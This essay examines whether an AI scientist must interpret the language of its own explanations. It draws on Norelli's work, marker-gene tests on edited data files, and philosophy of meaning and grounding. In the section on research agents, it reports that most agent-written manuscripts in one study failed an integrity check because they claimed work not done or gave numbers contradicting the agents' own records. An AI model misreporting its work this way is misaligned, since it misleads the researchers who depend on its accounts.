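# Whether an AI scientist must interpret the language it uses to explain its findings

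## What an AI scientist is and what it means to interpret a word

An AI scientist is a computer system that forms hypotheses, tests them and reports the results with little human direction. Its reports use words or symbols, such as a sentence about a gene, an equation or a formal proof. Readers bring their own understanding of the terms, but it is less obvious whether the system needs one too. Norelli (2023) argues in *Artificial Scientific Discovery* that a machine that does original research must develop its own interpretation of the language in which it explains its findings.

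Suppose such a system reports that "gene X marks cell type Y", a common form of sentence in biology. A marker gene is much more active in one type of cell than in others, so biologists can use its activity to identify that type. For instance, the gene PECAM1 marks endothelial cells, which line the blood vessels. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, spelled out what this means for one dataset, which records gene activity in single cell nuclei from the human hamstring tendon. For PECAM1 and three other genes, they compare the gene's average activity in the endothelial cells with its average in all the other cells, subtracting the second from the first. PECAM1 is the marker among these four if its difference is the largest, which it is in the original dataset.

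Zhang and Li gave the file to several AI systems and asked which of the four genes was the marker. All sixteen runs answered PECAM1. This does not show that the system, and not only the biologist who reads its answer, knows what "PECAM1 is the marker" means about the data, because that answer is common in the biological literature. A good definition of "marker" would not show it either, since a model could take one from the same literature. It would be better evidence if the system could tell a file for which the sentence is true from one for which it is false, so Zhang and Li altered the file. When they deleted PECAM1, one system wrote that the gene was "not in the dataset's gene list" but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left". When they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a gene that normally marks muscle stem cells, PAX7 became the marker by the same arithmetic, but eleven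 of the sixteen runs still answered PECAM1.

Those eleven runs don't show whether the systems that produced them know what "marks" means. A human biologist might also distrust a file that contradicts settled biology. And the question asked which marker "was used to identify" the cells, which could be read as asking what the original researchers did, and no edit to the file changes that. The five runs that switched to PAX7 at least behaved as a system would if it applied the sentence to the file it was given.

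### What research agents do

The idea of an AI scientist is older than language models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) traces it to programs of the 1980s that rediscovered physical laws from data, and to Adam, a "robot scientist" of the 2000s that generated hypotheses about yeast genetics, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. People designed Adam's model of yeast, its assays and its search space in advance, so there was little doubt about where its terms got their meaning.

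Most AI scientists of late 2026 are research agents, built around a language model that can run code, use tools or order experiments. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts: retrieval of published papers, tools and generated code, several agents with distinct roles (one of them usually a critic), repeated revision, a memory or shared notebook and, in a minority of systems, control of laboratory hardware. The agent writes code, runs it, reads the output and repeats this until it has an answer or a manuscript. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a statement of scope, some papers and an instruction not to stop, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs on five subjects in optimization and the physical sciences. The two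 researchers expect to need months to review this work, and found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), agents chose a research question and carried the investigation through to a physical experiment, which could not start until a separate safety agent approved it. In biomedicine, laboratories have confirmed several findings from AI scientists, but according to *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang and colleagues, 2026), the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". Results are uneven. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues had nine leading agents each write follow-ups to fifteen scientific papers, in directions proposed by scientists who had written those papers. None of the 135 manuscripts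 met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed that check on eleven of its fifteen manuscripts.

"Little human direction" is a matter of degree. Bisht and colleagues call a system a co-scientist, rather than an autonomous scientist, when people keep at least one of four jobs: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, carrying out the experiments or interpreting the results. The last job matters here because a person who reads every result and decides what it means may be supplying an interpretation that the machine lacks, and nobody would notice the lack. Interpreting results is a substantial job in the natural sciences, where an attempt to make a new material can take months and the result "must itself be interpreted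 before it counts as evidence", as Bisht and colleagues put it.

### Explanations and interpreters

An explanation, in Norelli's sense, is a string of words or symbols from which someone who understands it can predict new cases. For example, an adult who hears "This soap stings" can predict what the soap will do to the skin without ever having touched it, while a baby who hears the same sounds can predict nothing from them. This definition requires less than the everyday one because an explanation need not give a reason. "This soap stings" doesn't explain why the soap stings, and "PECAM1 marks endothelial cells" doesn't explain why the gene is active there, but both meet Norelli's definition because a competent reader can use them to predict the next case.

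The terms used in an explanation, such as "stings", "marks", "gene" and "force", are its explanatory vocabulary. Scientists sometimes have to add to it. Bisht and colleagues recall that in 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which an established theorem ruled out for periodic crystals. Explaining the pattern required recognizing a different kind of solid, the quasicrystal. Whoever introduces such a word has no earlier usage of it to copy, so new words are a harder test than "marks", which appears in many papers that language models are trained on.

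In Norelli's account, an interpreter determines whether an explanation, written as a string, holds for a given case. He writes the interpreter as a function *J* that takes a possible observation *x* and a string *e*, and returns 1 if *e* holds for *x* and 0 if it does not. A phenomenon is a set *P* of possible observations. It is explainable in a language if the language has a string *e* for which *J*(*x*, *e*) = 1 for every *x* in *P* and 0 for every *x* outside it. On this account, a language is a set of strings together with an interpreter, and the same string can pick out a different phenomenon under another interpreter.

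Norelli's example from Galileo shows how much the interpreter contributes. The explanation is, roughly, that four wandering stars circle a principal star, and the cases are sketches of Jupiter and its moons. One sketch shows only three moons. An interpreter that just counted points of light would return 0 for it, while one that allows for a moon hidden behind Jupiter or another moon would return 1. The word "marks", as in a gene that marks a type of cell, also leaves some room for interpretation. Zhang and Li dropped a question about a type of brain cell because the answer key named the gene BCAN, while by their arithmetic another gene, OLIG1, marked those cells more strongly. Whoever wrote the key seems to have applied the word by a different rule than Zhang and Li did.

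A fixed interpreter is one that people wrote and the system does not change. Python's interpreter, for example, evaluates whether "x > 3" holds when x is 5. Zhang and Li's subtraction of averages is a fixed interpreter for a single phrase. Norelli criticizes the reliance on fixed interpreters in program synthesis, where a system searches for a short program that fits some examples. He writes that the resulting program "only makes sense to a human", namely the one who designed the interpreter.

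A learned interpreter is one that a system acquires from examples of explanations paired with observations. CLIP, a neural network trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, can score how well a caption that mentions a dog fits a picture, even though nobody wrote a rule for what counts as a dog.

Norelli's thesis further requires that the system itself hold the interpreter, use it to check its explanations against observations, and be able to revise it. CLIP falls short because it proposes no explanations to check. A research agent would qualify if it proposed a marker gene, tested the proposal on the data in the file, dropped it when the data contradicted it, and narrowed its use of "marks" after finding a gene equally active in two cell types.

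Research agents do not fit neatly into these categories. An agent that analyzes a dataset uses a fixed Python interpreter, but the agent itself writes the line of Python that corresponds to the word "marks". Nobody has built in that step. If the agent reliably writes the right line, and a different one where "marks" means something else, it has a good part of an interpretation of its own, even though the Python interpreter does the arithmetic.

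### Finding, justifying and explaining

The word "research" covers finding a result, justifying it and explaining it to others. Machines have already done each of these without the other two.

OLIVAW, a program Norelli built to play the board game Othello, started with only the rules and learned from about 50,000 games against itself. It then beat the Italian champion 4–0 and won one of three games against a former world champion. By any ordinary standard, it had discovered a good deal about Othello. But it could output only a choice of move and an estimate of its chance of winning, and no human player could learn the game's principles from those. Norelli saw this as the limit of such programs as a model for a scientist.

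Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, justifies statements without explaining them. If a proof passes and rests on no unproved assumptions, the formal statement is true unless the checker itself is faulty. But Gusev and Bernal Neira write that Lean "checks the proof, not what the statement means". They mention a theorem in kinetic theory that Lean accepted as written. A human reviewer then noticed that a class of objects in the statement contained only the zero function, so the theorem held trivially and did not express what the mathematicians had wanted to know.

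It is also possible to explain a result without having found or justified it, as a teacher does when passing on someone else's work. The system that answered PECAM1 after Zhang and Li had deleted the gene from the file was in a similar position. Its answer was true and useful to the reader, but the file no longer supported it.

Agents can even justify their findings well and explain them badly within a single study. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks, with a ledger that tied 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. Audits by other agents reproduced every claim they tested. But at one point agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, the messages a server returns when it receives too many requests, and presented the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement. An audit that compared the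 plotted numbers with the files would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was the word "collapse".

An interpreter plays a different role in each achievement. OLIVAW could find good moves without interpreting any sentences, because the rules of Othello determined who had won. Justifying a claim requires something to decide whether the claim holds, but a fixed interpreter can do that. An explanation requires at least a reader who can interpret it, and Norelli holds that the machine must be able to interpret it too. He emphasizes explanation because he thinks that "there is no science beyond our language". Anyone who counts OLIVAW's discoveries as research will disagree with him from the start, partly about what "research" means.

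### Two uses of "grounding"

Writers on AI scientists use "grounding" in two senses that are easy to confuse. One is symbol grounding, the connection that makes symbols about things in the world and not only related to other symbols. Someone who looks up a word in a dictionary of a language they don't know finds only more unknown words, whereas for a speaker of the language, those words are connected to things such as soap, cells and planets. Philosophers disagree about what makes that connection.

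Zhang and Li use the term "evidence grounding" to mean that a conclusion depends on the data supplied. Their definition has three parts. The answer should stay the same under edits that leave the evidence intact, such as reshuffling the cells. If the evidence is removed, the answer should change, or the agent should say that the data are no longer enough to decide. If the evidence is reversed, the answer should change to the option the evidence now supports.

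A system's words could connect to the world without its answers depending on the data, and the reverse is also possible. A pathologist who has looked at stained endothelial cells for thirty years might answer "PECAM1" without opening the file. Her words connect to the world as well as anyone's, but her answer does not depend on the data. A ten-line script that subtracts the averages and prints the name of the top gene before "marks endothelial cells" would follow any swap Zhang and Li could make, but nobody would say it knows what an endothelial cell is. The two properties can also conflict. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes, the agents followed reversed data more often, because familiar names bring in outside knowledge that competes with the data.

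So showing that an agent follows or ignores its data does not settle whether its words mean anything to it. The larger issue also contains two separate questions. One is whether research requires a system to interpret its own explanations, and the other is whether current models do. An argument about what science is could settle the first without experiments on language models. The answer to the second depends on the particular system and may change with the next one.

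## The argument that an AI scientist needs its own interpretation

Norelli's argument grew out of a program that could win at Othello but could not teach it. In *OLIVAW*, Norelli and Panconesi (2021) set out to show that the method of AlphaGo Zero, which had mastered Go by playing against itself, would also work with ordinary hardware and free cloud services. Norelli later restated the aim in his thesis as discovering knowledge from scratch, and judged that the program fell short of it.

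OLIVAW is built around a neural network that takes a position *s* and returns a pair (*p*, *v*). *p* gives each possible move a probability, which should be higher for better moves. *v* rates the position from −1 for certain defeat to +1 for certain victory. The network alone is a rather weak player, so a search procedure uses it to explore the most promising continuations and produce better estimates of *p* and *v*. The network then trains on those estimates and on the results of the games. A new version replaces the old one if it wins significantly more often. OLIVAW began with random weights and went through twenty such generations in thirty days.

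In the deciding game of his match against OLIVAW, the former world champion Michele Borassi spent more than a third of his time on one counterintuitive move, which Norelli describes as the only way to avoid defeat. OLIVAW's estimate of its chances fell sharply at that move. A student of the game would want to know what the move accomplished, but could not learn that from a number between −1 and +1.

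Norelli did draw one general lesson from the training run. Early generations gave great weight to the corners of the board, as human beginners do, while later ones gave more weight to less obvious squares in the middle. An Othello book might well contain that observation, but Norelli made it himself by plotting where the crucial moves fell in each generation. He concluded that "knowledge is such if it can be transmitted to us", and that AlphaGo falls short because it cannot write a book that would help people play better Go.

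### Explanatory Learning

*Explanatory Learning* (Norelli, Mariani and colleagues, 2022) then described a machine that could communicate its findings. The paper defined a class of problems in which a machine has to learn what explanations mean before it can use them or produce its own.

They start from a universe *U*, the set of all possible observations. A language *L* is a pair (Σ, *J*), where Σ is a finite collection of short strings and *J* is the interpreter. As in the thesis, a phenomenon is explainable in *L* if one of these strings holds for exactly the observations in that phenomenon. Without the restriction to short strings, a system could explain any finite phenomenon by listing its members, all of which it would have to know first.

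Norelli and colleagues then pose two problems. In the communication problem, the learner receives an explanation *e*₀ of a phenomenon it has never observed, in a language it does not know. It also receives other explanations in the same language, each paired with observations labeled 1 or 0 according to whether the explanation holds. The learner must build an approximate interpreter from these pairs and use it to decide whether *e*₀ holds for a new case.

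In the scientist problem, the learner is not given *e*₀. It has the same paired examples from other phenomena, but for the new one it has only a small set of labeled observations, *D*₀. It must find an explanation that fits them and then predict further cases. This is solvable because the new phenomenon is guaranteed to be explainable in *L* and *D*₀ is guaranteed to be representative, meaning that every other explainable phenomenon disagrees with at least one observation in *D*₀.

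### A universe of four objects

For example, let *U* contain a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, and let Σ contain the strings "mip", "tov" and "mip tov". Under one interpreter, *J*₁, "mip" holds for red things and "tov" for squares. Under another, *J*₂, "mip" holds for circles and "tov" for blue things. Under both, "mip tov" holds for the things that "mip" and "tov" each hold for.

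| String and interpreter | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mip" under *J*₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "mip" under *J*₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "tov" under *J*₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "tov" under *J*₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "mip tov" under *J*₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "mip tov" under *J*₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string "mip" explains the set of red things under *J*₁ and the set of circles under *J*₂. Under *J*₂, no string picks out the set of red things, so that set cannot be explained. Four objects have sixteen subsets, and three strings can explain at most three of them under any one interpreter.

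In the communication problem, a learner that has seen only that "mip" holds for the red circle and fails for the blue square cannot tell *J*₁ from *J*₂, because they agree on both objects. It could tell them apart if it knew whether "mip" holds for the red square. Even a learner that has worked out what both words mean under *J*₁ might not know whether "mip tov" means "red and square" or "red or square". To find out, it needs labeled examples of "mip tov" or of other two-word strings.

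For the scientist problem, suppose the learner already has *J*₁ and observes a new phenomenon that includes the red square but not the red circle. This rules out "mip", but "tov" and "mip tov" both still fit, so the two observations are not representative. The answer is "tov" if the phenomenon also includes the blue square and "mip tov" if it doesn't.

That last step relies on the guarantee that the phenomenon is explainable. Suppose the phenomenon consists of the red square and the blue circle. The learner sees that the red square belongs and that the red circle and the blue square do not, settles on "mip tov", and wrongly predicts that the blue circle does not belong. It makes this mistake, even though its explanation fits everything it has seen, because no string in the language describes this phenomenon.

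### Meaning as practical consequences

Norelli and colleagues take their notion of meaning from *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce held that our conception of a thing is our conception of its practical effects and nothing more. Calling something hard means that many other substances will not scratch it, and calling it heavy means that it will fall if no force opposes it. He treated the word "force" the same way, and dismissed as self-contradictory a textbook's statement that we understand the effect of force but not what force is.

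In Explanatory Learning, the consequences of a string are the cases for which it holds. A rule that requires exactly one pyramid means the same as a rule that requires at least one and at most one, because both hold for the same cases. A learner therefore shows that it has found the explanation by labeling new cases correctly, however the explanation is worded.

This notion is narrower than Peirce's. He identified the meaning of a thought with the habits of action it produces, including how it would lead someone to act in circumstances that may never arise. A chemist who accepts that a substance is hard may choose a different tool to cut it. The interpreter *J* represents only the verdict on each observation, not the choice of tool.

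### The argument in steps

Norelli does not number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A result counts as scientific knowledge only if its discoverer can transmit it to people as an explanation.
2. To find and check explanations, a scientist needs an interpreter that determines which observations each explanation fits.
3. The language of explanation has to change as science meets new phenomena, while remaining understandable.
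4. A fixed interpreter written by people cannot do this job for a machine, because the strings then make sense only to those people and because the interpreter cannot change with the language.
5. Therefore an AI scientist must learn an interpreter for itself and be able to adjust it.

In Norelli's own words, a true artificial scientist "can only emerge when a machine can autonomously interpret symbols".

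### Discovery without explanation

The premise that knowledge must be transmissible is about explanation, and it applies to discovery only if one already agrees that an unexplained discovery is not science. Norelli defends this view against a short story that Ted Chiang published in *Nature* in 2000. In the story, "metahumans" do all the original research and share it with one another by neural transfer, while human journals print second-hand translations. Norelli replies that the fear behind the story misrepresents science, which he calls "the art of explaining nature to humans".

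But Chiang's metahumans make discoveries and tell one another about them, and presumably they understand what they say. Their human audience can't follow them. If they aren't scientists, the reason can't be that they have no interpretation of their own.

Conversely, knowledge can reach people even if the machine interprets nothing. Top Othello players train and analyze their games with programs such as Edax, which, like OLIVAW, only rate positions. A player who compares enough ratings may arrive at a principle and write it down. The player then supplies the explanation, much as Norelli did with the corners. Norelli would answer that he is looking for a peer of human scientists, not a tool for them, and that a peer should be able to write its own book. That is a reasonable goal for AI research, but it does not follow from the nature of knowledge.

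The need for an interpreter to check explanations is more plausibly part of discovery. It arises whenever a system's hypotheses are strings that it tests against data. In Norelli and colleagues' system, one network proposes explanations and another interprets them, counting how many of the available observations each proposal fits. A poor interpreter does more damage than a poor proposing network. If the proposing network never produces the right string, the system can at least report that it found no explanation. A poor interpreter may reject the right string, or accept it and then apply it wrongly.

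A system that tests sentences needs something to interpret them, but this doesn't show that the interpreter must be the system's own. A proof checker can interpret formal statements, and in a laboratory a human colleague could judge from each result whether the hypothesis holds. The conclusion that the system needs its own interpreter therefore depends on the case against fixed interpreters.

### Whether a program makes sense to the system that found it

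Norelli makes that case against two established approaches. Inductive logic programming searches for a logical rule that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. A person must first translate the observations into logical formulas, and a human expert interprets the resulting rule. Program synthesis can take raw data, but it too relies on an interpreter that people wrote, so Norelli argues that its programs make sense only to those people.

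This charge is hard to reconcile with the notion of meaning that Norelli and colleagues take from Peirce. Suppose a synthesis system finds the program "x > 3", runs it on every available case, keeps it because it fits, and uses it to predict new cases. If the meaning of the program consists of its consequences for those cases, the system has the program's whole meaning. Someone born with a full command of English would understand it no less than the rest of us, so getting the interpreter from its designers, rather than learning it, does not make the system understand the program any less.

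The experiments in *Explanatory Learning* raise the same difficulty. A handwritten program labeled the observations used to train the learned interpreter. Where the interpreter and the program give the same labels, the strings have the same meaning for both by the paper's own standard.

One better reading of the charge concerns tolerance for imperfect language. People can follow the direction "After the small tower, turn right" even though a dictionary defines a tower as tall. Norelli and colleagues expect a learned interpreter to handle such strings better than a fixed one, and they tested this in a small artificial world. Another reading is that the system's words may not mean anything to the system itself, however well it sorts cases. This is a question about symbol grounding. Peirce's maxim does not settle it for philosophers who think meaning involves more than consequences, or who think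 a speaker can borrow a word's meaning from others.

The version of the argument that matters most for research is about rigidity. Norelli wants a map between signs and meanings that stays adjustable after the system has built it, rather than one "carved in stone". In *Towards Language-driven Scientific AI*, Gómez-Pérez (2022) reached a similar position for more practical reasons, proposing natural language as the main medium for scientific AI because fixed formalisms can be brittle and cover only what people manage to represent explicitly. Both objections depend on whether a fixed interpreter can still work when science needs new words, and neither requires a view about whether a program "makes sense" to a machine.

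### What definitions can and cannot add

A fixed interpreter can accept new words if they come with definitions. If we add "and", "or" and "neither" to the language in the *J*₁ example, the set containing the red square and the blue circle, which had no explanation before, can be explained as "mip and tov or neither". A system could define a new word, "zem", as short for that phrase, and the interpreter would only have to replace the word with the phrase.

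On the traditional account of definitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, this is always possible. A proper definition must meet the criteria of eliminability and conservativeness. Eliminability requires that every sentence with the new word be equivalent to some sentence without it. Conservativeness requires that the definition not make any statement in the old vocabulary provable that wasn't provable before. A definition may still add a concept, in the sense that the old language had no single predicate for it, but it doesn't add any condition on the world that the old language couldn't already express.

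In Norelli's framework, definitions do somewhat more than this, because Σ contains only short strings. If the limit is three words, "mip and tov or neither" is too long, but defining "zem" to mean the same thing makes it possible to explain a phenomenon that could not be explained before. It also makes the search easier, since a system can try one word instead of looking for the right combination of five. Program synthesis can benefit in the same way, by saving a useful program under a name and reusing it in later ones. None of this requires changing the underlying interpreter.

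Other words cannot be introduced by definition. Suppose the universe gains a fifth object, a second red square that looks just like the first but is magnetic. "Mip" and "tov" hold for both squares, so any phrase built from those words applies to both squares or to neither, and cannot define "magnetic". Logicians test for this with Padoa's method, which looks for two interpretations that agree on all the old words but disagree on the new one. Here, one interpretation makes the first square magnetic and the other makes the second square magnetic, while the colors and shapes stay the same. "Magnetic" therefore has to enter as a new primitive term, and someone has to supply a way of telling what it applies to, such as holding the object near iron filings.

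Evert Beth proved the converse for classical first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". If a theory and the interpretation of its old terms always determine what the new term applies to, then the new term can be explicitly defined in the old ones. In such languages, every new term is therefore either definable in the old terms or adds something that their interpretation doesn't determine.

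It is less clear how many of science's new words are of each kind. "Quasicrystal" seems definable as a solid whose atoms are ordered but do not repeat periodically, so a fixed interpreter that already covered atoms, order and periodicity could interpret it. Theoretical terms such as "force" are harder to define. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers found it difficult, if not impossible, to reduce the theoretical statements of physics to statements about observations. Some then suggested that a theory implicitly defines its own terms, but such a definition violates at least one of the two criteria. If that is right, some of the most important words in science are not abbreviations for anything people could already say.

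So the premise about fixed interpreters is partly right, because definitions alone will not always be enough. But a new primitive does not require a learned interpreter. An engineer can attach a magnetometer to the system and write a line of code that applies "magnetic" to any object with a reading above some threshold. The system can then use the word, though it needed the engineer to add it.

A research agent might not need the engineer. If it can order the measurement, it can write the line of code for "magnetic" itself, as it does for "marks", and adjust the threshold later if the code labels the wrong objects as magnetic. Norelli's objection therefore applies to systems whose vocabulary only people can extend, not to every system that expresses its hypotheses as programs.

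### Vocabulary change outside the formalism

The remaining premise is that the language of explanation must change as science does. Norelli writes that its vocabulary and rules "slowly but inevitably change over time", which is hard to dispute for science as a whole but isn't true of every discovery. His favorite example, Galileo's report that four wandering stars circle a principal star, described a new finding in existing vocabulary. Norelli and colleagues point out that Galileo had learned from books and teachers what Jupiter is and what it means for one body to have a period around another. Many ordinary findings, including any new marker gene, can also be stated in existing terms. A system that could never change its vocabulary might still do a good deal of original research, and it would fail only where the existing terms were inadequate.

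Explanatory Learning does not model cases in which the existing language is inadequate, because it guarantees that each new phenomenon can be explained in that language and keeps the set of strings fixed. Norelli also requires that every symbol in the test explanations has appeared in training. For his experiments, he chose training rules in which each word and grammatical construction occurred at least once. A test explanation can therefore combine familiar words in a new way, but it cannot contain a new word.

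The learned interpreter also ignores attributes that its training explanations never mentioned, which Norelli and colleagues present as an advantage. In their artificial world, some pyramids point up and others down. They write that if none of the training rules mentioned direction, the interpreter would treat all pyramids as equal, even if 90% of those in the data pointed up. They suggest that designers could use this to keep an attribute such as skin color out of a system's explanations. For a scientist, though, this is a serious handicap. If direction turned out to matter and no earlier explanation had mentioned it, the interpreter could not help the scientist discover its importance. The interpreter is limited by the explanations its teachers happened to give, much as a handwritten one is limited by what its programmers wrote.

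The framework also does not require the interpreter to adapt after training. Norelli concludes by calling for an interpreter that the system can adjust, but the learned interpreter is as fixed as Python's when the system encounters a new phenomenon. Norelli and colleagues acknowledge a different gap: the system receives a representative set of observations and does not have to collect them by experiment.

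Their framework thus describes a student learning the existing language of a science better than it describes a scientist who has to extend that language. In the universe of four objects, none of the three original strings fits the phenomenon that consists of the red square and the blue circle. A learner that has seen all four objects will discover this and can report it, but it has no way to add a fourth string.

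A model closer to Norelli's argument would let the learner add a word to the language. The learner might call the new phenomenon "zem", pair the word with labeled objects, and pass these examples to a second learner that has never seen the word. If the second learner could then apply "zem" correctly to other objects, the language would have changed and remained understandable, as Norelli's premise requires. A universe of four objects is too small for this test because the examples would use up most of it.

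## What philosophers mean by grounding, and what it asks of a research agent

A teacher who introduces "zem" can show the learner which objects it applies to, but scientists often name things that nobody can point to yet. Suppose a research agent analyzes gene activity in tendon samples from forty donors and finds that the same twelve genes are unusually active in some of the samples. Nothing in the donors' records, such as age or injury, accounts for the pattern. The agent proposes an unobserved cause, names it "factor K", and reports that factor K raises the activity of the twelve genes. The cause might be a hormone, an infection or a faulty freezer at one of the hospitals.

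"Gene" and "activity" had meanings long before the agent used them, but "factor K" is new. Most of the philosophical debate about language models concerns established words, and a theory that is easy to apply to "gene" may be hard to apply to "factor K".

### The Chinese room and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions about it, all in Chinese, which he cannot read. He follows the rules to choose which Chinese characters to send back, and his answers look like those of a fluent speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because in the room he does what a computer does when it runs a program and still understands no Chinese.

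*Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) reviews the main replies. Many critics hold that Searle is only a component, and that the understanding would belong to the whole system of man, rules and room. Nunes and Antunes suppose that the rules exactly simulate a particular person who speaks Chinese. If such a simulation understands what the person understands, the man's ignorance is irrelevant, because he is only part of what runs it. Searle also argued that programs are pure syntax and that syntax cannot produce meaning. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied that step by applying it to recipes. A recipe is also pure syntax, and syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, so by the same reasoning nobody could bake a crumbly cake by following one. These replies allow for a program that understands, but they don't show that any existing program does.

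If Searle is right, research agents understand nothing, but much research doesn't require understanding. This makes his argument awkward to use against AI scientists. He grants that the room answers questions as well as a Chinese speaker would. By the same reasoning, a room could coin a Chinese expression for factor K, work through the data and correct its hypothesis.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's worry into the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asked how a system's symbols could have meaning for the system itself, when the meaning of the symbols in the Chinese room is "parasitic on the fact that the symbols have meaning for us". He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. He proposed connecting symbols to two kinds of sensory representation. Iconic representations preserve the shapes that objects project onto the senses, and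 categorical ones keep only the features that distinguish one category from others. A categorical representation works much like Norelli's learned interpreter, since it determines whether a word applies to what the system senses. By Harnad's standard, "factor K" would have a meaning for the agent once the agent could tell from measurements which samples K had affected.

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighboring islands talk by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus that has never seen land taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages. It then cuts the cable and answers each speaker in the other's place. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail if someone asks how to build a coconut catapult, because it has no idea what a coconut is. They define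 meaning as a relation between linguistic form, such as marks or sounds, and something outside language, especially what the speaker intends to communicate. A system trained only on form, they argue, has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

The prediction about catapults has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. The definition of meaning is harder to test, and researchers disagree about it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

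A research agent is in a better position than the octopus. Its data file is also a string of characters, but the numbers in it came from tendon tissue and a sequencing machine, not from someone trying to communicate. It is as if the octopus had a wire to a thermometer on the island. Bender and Koller's argument is about learning from text, so it leaves open whether such readings would help.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

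Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the things it refers to. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine can exist. They know what a postage stamp is without having considered everything that could be one. A stamp might be made of clear glass or be too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. We would recognize these as stamps because we know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. In physics, *f* = *ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them, and most people who use it can say little about what forces and masses ultimately are.

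On this view, a word's meaning is its conceptual role, or how its concept relates to other concepts, and reference is an optional part of that role. Whether a language model has the right concepts depends on how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach a model many of these relations because human concepts shaped the text. They grant that the octopus could not pick out a coconut, but compare it to people who meant something by "water" without knowing that water is H₂O.

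"Factor K" acquires meaning most easily under conceptual role theory, because the term starts to gain a role as soon as the agent reasons with it. In the agent's reasoning, K makes twelve genes more active, is absent from some donors and is distinct from age. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner note that theories of conceptual role traditionally also require sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. The agent should therefore infer that removing K would make the genes less active, and it should be able to interpret "a drug that blocks factor K" without having the phrase explained. If it used the term once in a summary and drew no conclusions from it, the term would have hardly any role.

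A word's role may still not determine what it refers to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets believed the same things about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

The same thing could happen with factor K. Two agents in different cities find the same pattern in the same genes, and both name its cause "factor K". The cause is a hormone in the first city and a freezer in the second, so "factor K circulates in the blood" is true in the first and false in the second, even though the term has the same role in both agents' reasoning. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that the roles will diverge once the agents do experiments, much as "water" acquired connections to "hydrogen" and "oxygen".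 That seems right, but the two reports were about different things before anyone did the experiments.

### Borrowing a meaning from other speakers

Externalists instead conclude from Twin Earth that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) illustrates this with Luke, a logic student who has been told only one thing about Peano, that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel actually proved it. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though what he believes about Peano fits Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

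Putnam added that speakers rely on experts. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but they are still wrong when they point at an elm and say "this is a beech", because they use "beech" for whatever tree experts call by that name. Philosophers call this semantic deference. Putnam, Saul Kripke and Tyler Burge made the view standard. Kripke described a word's history as starting with a baptism, in which someone attaches the word to a thing. Other speakers then pick it up from one another.

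If this is how reference works, a language model's lack of experience matters much less, because it learns from text in which people have already used words to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's "Peano" refers to Peano if the model belongs to our linguistic community, and they leave open whether it does. Membership might require intending to use words as the community does, but they think a very thin intention would be enough, since children refer to things without being able to say anything about reference. They also describe Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to converse through it. Most people would presumably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano.

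An externalist of this kind has no reason to require an agent to interpret established words for itself. The sentence "PECAM1 marks endothelial cells" could have its ordinary meaning in the agent's report even if the agent could not apply the word "marks" to any data file.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that this is too easy. In their example, Sita sees a baseball or cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what it is and thinks she means that kind of bat. Her statement is still false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages. In their view, a model has no such intentions, so its output has no meaning. They allow that a speaker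 can borrow someone else's intention, as Sita would if she repeated an overheard remark about a bat without knowing which kind was meant, but they think this is rare.

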